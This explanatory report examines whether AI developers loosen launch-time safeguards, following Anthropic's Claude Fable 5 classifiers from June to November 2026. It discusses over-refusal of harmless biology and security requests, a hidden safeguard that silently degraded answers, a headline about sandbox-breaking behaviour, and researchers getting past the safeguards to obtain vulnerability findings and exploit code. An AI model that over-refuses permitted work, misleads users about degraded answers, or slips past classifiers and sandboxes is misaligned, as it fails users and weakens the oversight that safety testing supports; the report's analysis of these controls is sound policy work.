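# Are launch-time restrictions on AI models loosened later, and how can a promise to loosen them be judged?

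## What a launch-time restriction is and the ways it can be loosened

A launch-time restriction is a limit on what a newly released AI model will do, or for whom, that the company describes as stricter than it expects to need later. AI companies often release models with such limits, and commonly add that they will relax them as they learn more. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it called the model's safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal" and said it aimed to make them block fewer harmless requests. Customers and officials who rely on such statements need to know whether companies do loosen these restrictions later, and how to judge the promise before the outcome is known. People use "loosening" both for changes that don't reduce safety and for changes that reduce it considerably, and a company can announce either with the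 same figure, so some terms need defining first.

### How the restrictions work

One layer of protection is built into the model itself through refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to answer acceptable requests and decline harmful ones. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this method is brittle because it focuses on the apparent intent of the request. They worded a technical question about setting off firework material in two ways and put both versions to o3, an OpenAI model trained this way. It answered the neutral version in full and refused the blunter one, although the same information would have answered both.

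Developers therefore also put classifiers around the model, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those that appear to fall in a forbidden area. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. Safety training alone stopped 14% of the attempts, and adding classifiers raised this to over 95%.

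To build a classifier, the team wrote lists of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained on the examples. In their chemical-weapons version, explaining high-school chemistry was permitted and purifying restricted chemicals was forbidden. The trained classifier scores text for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. A developer can change the scoring or the threshold independently, or change both, without changing the model. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the anonymous tester seconds0 warns that any measured block rate applies only to the time of the test, because the classifier runs on the company's servers and may behave differently next month under the same model name.

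Fable 5 has a fallback that passes blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice, then an answer labelled with the weaker model's name. That model then answers in the conversation until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. Programmers who use Fable 5 through its developer interface get a refusal unless they set up the fallback themselves. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a similar arrangement. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), it sends suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, and repeated flags can lead it to send all of that account's requests there.

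A fallback makes a block less disruptive for the user, which can be mistaken for loosening the restriction. At launch, requests blocked by Fable 5's biology classifier went to another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, and by August they went to the newer Opus 5. The switch helped people whose requests were still blocked, but it didn't let anyone do more with Fable 5.

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a developer deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic has published the rules that define this margin for cybersecurity. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits or breaking into a network to test it, which both security professionals and criminals do. They should allow debugging, patching and reading logs. "Low-risk dual use" falls between these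 groups and includes finding software flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them, which makes up much of the safety margin.

Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Its second reason for having a margin was that many jailbreaks get an attacker only slightly past the line and into the margin, where the material is probably harmless.

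### False positives, misses and one worked example

A classifier produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a miss when it lets a harmful one through. Anthropic's launch promise was about false positives, but whether a company can keep such a promise safely depends on the misses.

Suppose users ask a model 10,000 biology questions, of which 10 are harmful. At launch, the classifier blocks 9 of the harmful questions and 2,000 harmless ones. Some months later, the company wants to loosen the restriction. It could train a better classifier that still blocks 9 harmful questions but only 300 harmless ones. Or it could keep the old classifier and raise the score a question must reach to be blocked. The system would then also block only 300 harmless questions, but it would block only 7 of the harmful ones.

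| | Harmful questions blocked (of 10) | Misses | False positives (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch classifier | 9 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Better classifier | 9 | 1 | 300 |
| Launch classifier, laxer threshold | 7 | 3 | 300 |

The company can truthfully announce either change as "85% fewer false positives". But only the laxer threshold reduces protection, because three harmful questions now get an answer instead of one.

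The laxer threshold allows answers to 1,700 more harmless questions, but also two more harmful answers. That tradeoff would be worthwhile on many subjects, but probably not on growing dangerous pathogens. The headline figure leaves out the additional harmful answers, so nobody outside the company can weigh them against the benefit.

The example also shows why user complaints are a poor guide. Of the 2,009 questions that the launch classifier blocks, only 9 are harmful. Many of the people who asked the 2,000 harmless ones will complain, but nobody complains when the classifier lets a harmful question through.

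The false-positive rate depends on what the wrong blocks are divided by. Two thousand wrong blocks are 20% of 10,000 biology questions, but only 0.2% of traffic if those questions arrived among a million on all subjects. The figures for Fable 5 at launch also used different denominators, so they could all be right. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. seconds0 found that the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions. It blocked all 15 in high-school biology and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. That sample was small, and half of its questions were deliberately drawn from biology, chemistry and medicine.

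The example closely resembles a real case. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic announced a change that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. It had added detailed exemptions for benign uses to the classifier's rules, then retrained the classifier on new examples, which sounds much more like the second row of the table than the third. But all it said about misses was that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. A classifier that had gone from catching 9 in 10 cases to catching 7 in 10 would arguably fit that description.

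### Five kinds of loosening

A loosening step is one identifiable change that lets users do something a restriction previously blocked. The five kinds are a more accurate classifier, a less strict threshold, a narrower forbidden area, exemptions for verified users, and an end to the restriction.

A more accurate classifier need not reduce precaution, provided someone has checked how many harmful requests it misses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) checked this for a series of Anthropic systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had people attack each system, because real attackers rephrase until something works and a fixed list of harmful questions would have undercounted the misses. They then counted the serious holes, defined as techniques that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The older system refused 0.073% of ordinary traffic, and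 attackers found 13 serious holes in 695,000 attempts. The newest refused 0.05%, and attackers found one in about 198,000 attempts. Refusals of ordinary traffic and serious holes both became rarer, though counts of holes this low leave room for luck.

Sharma and colleagues had started from a much worse place. Their prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's consumer site, which would have made it unusable as a product. An improved method brought the rate down to about 1.74% for the same forbidden area. The improvement mixed a longer list of permitted content, new thresholds and more varied training data, and the totals do not separate the three. What speaks against a simple trade of safety for convenience is that fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded against the new version. (The attackers had not had a chance to adapt to it, as the team acknowledges.)

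If the classifier stays the same, loosening its threshold can only reduce precaution or leave it unchanged, because the looser threshold applies to harmful and harmless requests alike. Shrinking the safety margin around an unchanged classifier has the same effect. Choosing a threshold means judging how many more false positives to accept for fewer misses, or the reverse. Sharma's team tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One of those limits, itself a judgement, was a rise of no more than half a percentage point on a set of ordinary multi-turn conversations. Anthropic had the opposite priority when it launched Fable 5, and accepted many false positives to reduce misses.

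Narrowing the forbidden area changes the rule about what counts as harmful. OpenAI did this when it stopped refusing every prompt that seemed to seek advice on wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues describe the new test as whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so a question about how car thieves work now gets a broad overview. This kind of loosening does reduce precaution in the area no longer forbidden, and the company has to argue that the area was never very dangerous. Sometimes that argument is good, as when Anthropic reasons that if many widely available models can already find a given software flaw, it is better to let Fable find it too, so that someone can fix it. OpenAI's new rule is also stricter in some cases. GPT-5, which was trained under the new approach, declined to give the specifics in the neutrally worded fireworks question that o3 had answered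 in full.

This kind of step also makes the numbers hard to interpret. A block that was correct under the old rule becomes a false positive under the new one, so the count can improve without the classifier becoming more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced Fable 5's successor in September 2026, reported a 60% fall in cybersecurity blocks and attributed part of it to now allowing users to look for vulnerabilities. One passage applies the 60% to false positives and another applies it to interventions per session, which is a different quantity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model is more useful here because it reports both lower block rates on defensive work and the share of harmful test requests that the classifiers caught, which was nearly all of them.

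A company can exempt users it has vetted from a restriction while keeping it in place for the public. This is called trusted access. The argument for it is that some requests don't reveal their purpose. When OpenAI introduced its programme for cybersecurity, it gave the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code, which could be the first step in fixing them or in an attack. Anthropic's version is Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Within such a programme, precaution is reduced, and protection depends on the vetting and any safeguards that remain. Because the restriction stays the same for everyone else, a company can point to a growing programme for years while ordinary users notice no change.

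Ending a restriction removes whatever protection it provided. The loss may be large, or it may be nothing if the danger turned out to be imaginary or another safeguard now provides the same protection. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its first Mythos-class model from the public and gave it only to selected defenders of critical software. Anthropic ended the withholding for that class in June by releasing Fable 5, and justified the release by citing the new classifiers, which are themselves a launch-time restriction.

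### Five questions to ask of a promise

A promise to "reduce false positives" doesn't specify which of these changes the company intends to make. Anyone judging the promise can ask five questions.

1. Is there a date? Anthropic gave none for narrowing Fable 5's classifiers, though in the same announcement it gave exact days for the subscription terms: included in paid plans through 22 June, removed on 23 June.
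2. Is there a condition, that is, some state of affairs that would bring the loosening about? Anthropic expects to block high-risk dual use in cybersecurity "until we have better controls" on who gets access. That is a condition, but it comes without a test of when the controls are good enough.
3. Is there a published measure? The figure of under 5% of sessions gave readers a starting point but no target. A measure worth having covers misses as well as false positives and states what it divides by.
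4. Is there a named decision-maker? "We hope to narrow these safeguards" tells nobody whose job it is to decide, or whom to ask when nothing has happened.
5. Is there a consequence for failing? It could be a public explanation, an outside review, or the lapse of the restriction itself. Anthropic attached none at launch.

A promise that fails on all five may still come true. The company may not have known enough in launch week to commit itself. But a reader who believes such a promise is trusting the company's intentions and incentives, because the wording gives very little reason to believe it.

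### Two opposite doubts

One doubt about these promises is that the strictness will never end, because companies add launch-time restrictions readily and remove them rarely, or only in part. The way companies justify the restrictions gives this doubt some support. OpenAI applied its safeguards for high cybersecurity capability to GPT-5.3-Codex without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, because it could not rule the possibility out. That is a sensible reason for caution at launch, but ruling the possibility out would be a very demanding standard for lifting the restriction, since tests seldom rule anything out. New models also bring new reasons for caution. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattack tasks, even though it also reduced false positives below their level at Fable 5's launch. A company could therefore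 loosen the restrictions on every model it sells, in good faith, without its newest model ever becoming less strict.

The opposite doubt is that the company will end the strictness for commercial or political reasons, without evidence. Blocked users complain and can take their money elsewhere, while harmful requests that get through go unnoticed until someone is harmed. A company that adopted a restriction without firm evidence can also easily drop it that way. It need only report that it has learned more, and "85% fewer false positives" will sound like proof of that, whichever row of the table the figure came from.

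A promise to loosen a restriction needs both a date and a condition to address the worries about permanence and evidence. A date alone addresses the worry about permanence but worsens the one about evidence, because the restriction would end that day whatever the tests showed. If the promise sets only a condition, the company can avoid loosening the restriction by never running the tests. The promise also needs a rule for what happens if the date arrives before the evidence is available.

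## Who gains from keeping a restriction and who gains from lifting it

When a promise to loosen a restriction has no date, test or penalty, the best guide to whether the company will loosen it is what the company will want at the time. That may differ from what it wanted at launch, even if it meant the promise and has learned nothing new since.

### Why a company may break a sincere promise

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The classic account, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), shows that a government that always picks the best policy for its current situation will typically do worse than one that binds itself to a rule. This is true even if the government can predict the effects of its policies and everyone agrees on the goal.

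One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. If people do build there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the protection. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

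The government in these examples weighs all the future effects of each decision, so it isn't short-sighted. But it ignores the fact that people made their earlier choices partly by guessing what it would do later. Those choices are fixed by the time it decides. In the two-period version of the model, the condition for the best plan includes a term for the effect of the later policy on people's earlier choices, multiplied by how much those choices matter. The later government leaves this term out, so its choice matches the best plan only if the term is zero.

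When a company launches a restricted model and promises to loosen the restrictions later, some customers build their work around the model because they expect the company to do so. The company therefore gains their business before it has loosened anything.

Suppose a developer's model blocks most questions in one scientific field, and the developer promises to lift the restriction in a year. (The figures here are invented.) Laboratories that would together pay $30 million a year will sign up if they believe the promise. The developer thinks lifting the restriction would add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a serious incident that people would blame it for, and that such an incident would cost it $10 billion. The expected cost is $10 million a year, which at launch the developer is happy to accept in return for $30 million of business.

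A year later, the laboratories have written software for the model and trained their staff to use it. If the restriction stays, most of them will grumble but remain, and the developer will lose only $4 million of business. Its rule for deciding is now:

**Lift the restriction if R > p × C**

Here R is the yearly revenue the developer would regain or save by lifting the restriction, p is the added yearly chance of an incident for which it is blamed, and C is what the incident would cost it. The developer keeps the restriction because R, at $4 million, is less than the expected yearly cost pC, at $10 million. It has learned nothing new about the danger. Laboratories that expected this would not have signed up, so the developer would also have been better off if it could have bound itself at the start.

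Modest changes in the numbers reverse the decision.

| Situation after a year | R | p | p × C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories are locked in | $4m | 1 in 1,000 | $10m | Keep |
| A rival offers an unrestricted model | $25m | 1 in 1,000 | $10m | Lift |
| The same rival, and tests show more danger than expected | $25m | 2 in 1,000 | $20m | Lift |
| Laboratories are locked in, but a better classifier cuts the danger | $4m | 1 in 5,000 | $2m | Lift |

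Only the last row matches what companies describe when they promise to loosen restrictions as they learn more. In the third row, the developer lifts the restriction because a rival is taking its customers, even though it has found that the model is more dangerous than it thought. The same rule can therefore keep a restriction in place forever or lift it without evidence.

The rule also includes only the developer's own gains and losses. The developer loses nothing from a harm that nobody traces to its model, and it can't lose more than everything it owns in a catastrophe. Both limits on its losses make it too willing to lift restrictions. But scientists may also gain much more from an answer than they pay for it, which would make the developer too willing to keep restrictions.

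### What favours keeping a restriction

A company can gain from strict restrictions at launch because they let it release a model earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even with overly broad safeguards. The company later estimated that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Programmers therefore got the model sooner, while the safeguards mostly hindered biologists. This benefit ends once the model is released, so something else must explain why a restriction would stay.

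Fear of blame gives AI developers a reason to keep restrictions. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Similarly, if someone uses an AI model to make a poison, people will ask who loosened the safeguards, but few will thank that person if the model helps thousands of students understand enzymes. Drug regulators have the same problem. Journalists can find people harmed by an approved drug, but patients who die because a good drug arrived too late seldom know that it would have saved them, and neither do their families.

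The argument applies less well to companies than to politicians, since customers also experience a blocked question as a loss and blame the company for it. But it suggests another reason for delay. Users will probably resent losing a capability they have had for months more than never having had it, so a company that isn't sure it can loosen a restriction permanently may prefer not to loosen it at all.

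Restrictions also tend to prevent the experience that could justify lifting them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. People and organisations avoid what has gone badly, so they never find out if they have judged it too harshly. They do discover when they have judged an option too favourably, because they keep choosing it. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the result to learners who choose a doubtful option less often without giving it up.

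A developer therefore finds it harder to discover that it has been too cautious than that it has been too lax. If it wrongly allows a class of questions, it may see incidents and correct the error, but if it wrongly blocks them, it sees no incidents, which is also what it would see if the block were preventing disasters. The economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet in government power, which grows in crises and shrinks only partly afterwards. The hot stove effect could produce a similar pattern in a company that didn't want one.

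Developers can still learn something from the requests they block. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it introduced a rule to keep all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. Its announcement of Fable 5.1 exempted eligible business customers from this rule. Staff who read a blocked question about lab results can tell that it was harmless, but they can't learn from blocked requests how much harm would follow if the model answered the ambiguous ones. The hot stove effect therefore makes it hard to narrow the forbidden area, though it is a weak excuse for leaving an inaccurate classifier alone.

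Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, because the learner doesn't abandon a disappointing option so quickly. But the learner also persists longer with options that really are bad, which could do very serious harm when dangerous pathogens are involved.

Waiting can also be valuable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness, when the development can't be undone and better information may arrive later. The gain from being able to decide after the information arrives is called quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument in a two-period model. The model fits a restriction on dangerous knowledge fairly well, because a company that lifts the restriction can restore it later but can't take back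 answers that people have already saved.

Suppose that lifting a restriction now would bring $2 million in benefits this year. Next year, there would be a 70% chance of a further $10 million in benefits and a 30% chance of a $20 million loss. On average, next year would bring a gain of $1 million, so lifting now is worth $3 million in total. If the company instead waits, learns which outcome to expect, and lifts the restriction only if it is the gain, it can expect $7 million. Without the chance to learn, waiting would be worth only $1 million, so the quasi-option value is $6 million. Waiting isn't always better, however. If this year's benefits were $8 million, lifting now would be worth $9 million, compared with $7 million for waiting.

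Fisher and Hanemann warn that analysts often replace uncertain quantities with their averages and so miss this value. The developer's rule above makes this mistake because it compares average gains with average losses and leaves out the possibility of knowing more next year.

However, waiting has this value only if the information arrives even when no one acts. When people can learn the consequences only by acting, the case for some action is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the Californian coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann think environmental decisions are more often like the second case.

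AI developers face both situations. They can find out how well a classifier resists attack by hiring people to attack it while the restriction is still in place, which supports waiting for the results. They may be able to learn how people use a model's answers only by letting some people have them, which supports a small trial. The argument doesn't support waiting while nobody runs tests or trials, because the company will learn nothing in the meantime.

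### What favours lifting a restriction

Paying customers lose out when safeguards wrongly flag harmless requests, and they can leave. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported on 1 September 2026 that safeguards which send users to weaker answers had been a major criticism from developers. The only person it named was Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly for this reason. Perla's evidence is second-hand, and his company benefits when customers spread their work over several models. Grush (2026) made a similar complaint in *I used to love Claude*, saying that Claude often treated harmless questions as signs of sinister intent. Grush had considered moving to Google's Gemini, but mainly because it was better value.

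Neither source shows whether any customers left. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1, it said the model addressed customer feedback about safeguards, price and data retention, which is stronger evidence that the complaints mattered. Axios concluded that the company was doing a lot to retain customers.

Public criticism can get a company to respond faster than lost sales can. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a dispute over requests that seemed aimed at building rival language models. Anthropic had planned to give these users worse answers without telling them. Prominent AI commentators objected as soon as the model came out on a Tuesday, and by late Wednesday the company had agreed to tell users and send their requests openly to Opus 4.8. The danger had not changed in those two days. Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept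 the restriction, so this is an example of a quick response to pressure rather than of loosening.

Rivals add to the pressure, because customers can leave more easily if another company will answer their questions. Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Some companies also account for competition in their safety policies. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

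Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a 2023 commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain the company's reasoning that less careful developers would take the lead if it stopped while others continued. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member compared the old approach to being tied to the mast, as Odysseus was so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Economists call this a commitment device, and Anthropic abandoned its own when keeping it began to look like a disadvantage. The company didn't lower any protection already in force, so the episode shows only that competition can weaken a promise about future strictness.

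### A prediction

If these forces work as described, companies should loosen restrictions quickly where many customers run into them and the possible harm is bounded (R is large and C is modest), and slowly where few customers are affected and the harm could be catastrophic (R is small and C is enormous). In the second case, blame, lack of experience and the value of waiting are also reasons to delay.

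When a restriction affects many customers but the harm could be catastrophic, a company has good reason to lift only part of it, allowing everyday questions while still blocking specialised ones. Anthropic did this in August 2026, two months after Fable 5 launched, when it made the model more useful for interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms but continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design. It is harder to predict what happens when few customers are affected and the harm is limited. Such restrictions may survive because nobody at the company has a reason to spend time on them.

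One announcement is weak evidence for the prediction, and earlier promises by other companies are a fairer test. The prediction would be wrong if companies often lifted restrictions on specialised, potentially catastrophic uses before those on everyday uses, or if widely resented restrictions with little at stake regularly lasted for years.

The timing of a change is better evidence of a company's motives than whether the prediction comes true, because a developer that cared only about the public would also start with common questions and bounded harms. If a company loosens a restriction after publishing better results on misses, it is probably acting on evidence. If it does so soon after a rival's release, with no new results on misses, the second row of the table describes the decision better.

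### When reputation is enough

AI companies launch models repeatedly, so if a company breaks one promise, customers may doubt its next one. Reputation could then make a promise self-enforcing, meaning that the company keeps it out of self-interest, without a contract or law requiring it to.

The earlier example shows when this works. If the developer keeps the restriction after a year, it avoids $10 million of expected cost and loses $4 million of revenue, so it gains $6 million by breaking its promise. Suppose it plans another launch at which a believable promise would again be worth $20 million. If customers are certain to notice the breach and stop believing the company, it would lose $20 million to gain $6 million, so it will keep its word. If there is only a 1 in 4 chance of that, the expected loss is $5 million, which is less than the $6 million gain, so the developer does better by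 breaking its promise.

A company's reputation gives it a reason to keep a promise when it expects more launches, cares about the income from them, and has customers who can recognise a breach and go elsewhere. Frequent releases strengthen this incentive, and Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5. Vague wording weakens it, because customers can hardly ever call a company late if it only hoped to narrow its safeguards "as soon as possible".

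Reputation can also be too weak to hold a company to a promise when the stakes are high. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's pause commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to its reputation, and that some people lost trust in the company's commitments after it dropped this one. Many had thought it was binding, although a footnote in the policy contained an escape clause. Anthropic accepted the damage because it thought falling behind would be worse.

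Competition and reputation usually both push a company to keep a promise to loosen a restriction, since customers who notice a broken promise can move to a less restrictive rival. A promise to loosen only when the evidence supports it is harder to enforce. Customers who wanted the restriction gone have little reason to complain if the company lifts it too early, and outsiders can't recognise the breach unless the company publishes what its classifiers miss.

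## Claude Fable 5: a promise to loosen, followed for five months

Anthropic's promise to loosen Fable 5's restrictions had no date, target or penalty, but the company loosened them three times between June and November 2026. It also tightened one of them during that period. Users ended up with far fewer blocks. Anthropic published good evidence that protection had held up in cybersecurity, but much less for biology, where failing to block a dangerous request could do more harm.

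### From withholding to a cautious launch

When Anthropic withheld its first Mythos-class model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public in April 2026, it considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It hoped to offer the same capabilities to everyone once it had developed safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. This promise had a condition but no date, and Anthropic itself would judge when it had met the condition, which it did in less than three months.

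Anthropic supported that judgement with test results when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful tasks, without finding any. A partner organisation sent harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But Anthropic also reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first trial.

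The launch ended the withholding but brought in much broader blocks on biology. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had stopped a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, whereas Fable 5's sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic hadn't trained its models for the task. Gene therapy researchers need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

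Security professionals and biology users both found the blocks too broad. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. He still defended the launch, arguing that the practical alternative to getting Opus about 5% of the time was getting it all the time. He wanted Anthropic to reduce the 5% to 1% and then to 0.1%, a more specific goal than anything the company had promised. Anthropic told Axios in June only that it was starting conservatively and working to improve over time.

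### A hidden safeguard and a suspension

The first two changes after launch didn't loosen any restrictions. In one, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback for requests that could help build rival language models, and recorded the change in the system card on 11 June. Anthropic had written that the original safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and it covered work such as designing AI chips and training systems.

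Making the hidden safeguard visible would raise the measured block rate even if Anthropic restricted the same requests. Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions counted fallbacks, which the hidden safeguard didn't produce, so the figure left it out. A visible block also shows people who want to evade it which requests are restricted, which gives a developer a reason to restrict a wider range and accept more false positives. The benefit to users is that they know which model is answering them.

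The second change came on Friday 12 June, when the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one.

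Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the researchers had reached only into the safety margin. It still trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

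Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it also reports that government testers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If its account is right, the tightening probably did more to reassure officials than to prevent attacks. Political pressure made the precaution stricter in this case, though people often suspect such pressure of ending precautions too early.

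In July, some users insisted that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). An outside testing firm found within a day that the model was unchanged and that the new classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Three rounds of loosening

Anthropic loosened the biology restrictions first, with the retrained classifier of 7 August, which cut fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which would make it more accurate. But the announcement also shows the classifier's boundary shifting to let through many requests that had been in the safety margin. The change therefore seems to combine a more accurate classifier with a smaller margin, and a smaller margin can let more harmful requests through.

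Anthropic narrowed its cybersecurity restrictions with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. It let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, having already explained that it wanted defenders to be able to scan their own code. It still blocked the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that people install, because attackers are more likely to have only those.

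The Fable 5.1 classifier also became more accurate on work that Anthropic had always meant to allow. Anthropic's system card lists incident response among the defensive tasks that the classifier blocked less often, so Anthropic addressed Lee's complaint roughly twelve weeks after launch. The new rule on source code probably also undid part of July's tightening. In June, a report that Fable 5 could find vulnerabilities had led to export controls. By September, Anthropic was letting every user ask the model to find them.

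Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cuts of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If nearly all blocks fell in those two areas, then about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the classifier became more accurate, but a laxer threshold could have produced the same percentages.

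| Date (2026) | Change | Kind of loosening | Reported effect on blocks | Evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release of a Mythos-class model as Fable 5 | End of the withholding, with new classifiers in its place | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Over 1,000 hours of outside attacks found no universal jailbreak |
| By 11 June | Hidden safeguard on building rival models becomes visible | None | No figure | None |
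| 1 July | Return from suspension with a stricter cyber classifier | None (a tightening) | More false positives in routine coding, no figure | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked |
| 7 August | New biology classifier | More accurate classifier and smaller safety margin | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A statement that it still "generally" triggers on harmful content |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Narrower forbidden area and more accurate classifier | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session | Share of harmful requests caught, plus several attack tests |
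| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | More accurate classifier, if it is as robust as Anthropic says | About 55% fewer blocks (cyber 60%, biology 40%) | A statement that it is as robust as Fable 5.1 |

### Why multiplying the cuts gives only a rough answer

Two successive cuts of 60% leave 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks (0.4 × 0.4), a fall of 84%. For biology, a cut of 85% followed by one of 40% leaves 9% (0.15 × 0.6), a fall of 91%. The blocks almost certainly fell a long way, but both totals are calculated from separate cuts and shouldn't be treated as measurements.

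The baseline for the cybersecurity cuts is unclear. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic's statement that the September cut is relative to the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5. That could mean the launch classifier, which the public used for only a few days, or the stricter one from July. For example, if Fable 5 produced 10 blocks per 100 sessions at launch and 15 after the July change (invented figures), a 60% cut from 15 would leave 6, and a second 60% cut would leave 2.4. That is 84% below the July level but only 76% below the launch level, because part of the September cut would have reversed the July increase. The system card reports lower false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but gives no percentage.

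The figures also cover different products. Anthropic gave the September figure for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. The November figure combines Claude Code with the Claude website and Cowork, a tool for office work. Programmers ask more questions that resemble hacking than people working on spreadsheets do, so a cut for one group isn't necessarily the same size for the other.

Anthropic also changed what it counted, from interventions per session in September to blocks in November. A count per session depends on how long sessions are. It also depends on the fallback, because one block can prevent later ones while the weaker model is answering.

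Users also change their behaviour. A biologist whom Fable 5 blocked throughout June may have stopped asking it about biology, which would reduce the count without any loosening. If the biologist returned after August with harder questions, the count would rise even though the classifier had improved.

Axios reported in September that Fable 5.1 would bring 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. But the system card for Fable 5.1 describes its biology safeguards as the same as Fable 5's. The September figure is therefore almost certainly the August cut reported again, and counting both 85% cuts would overstate the improvement.

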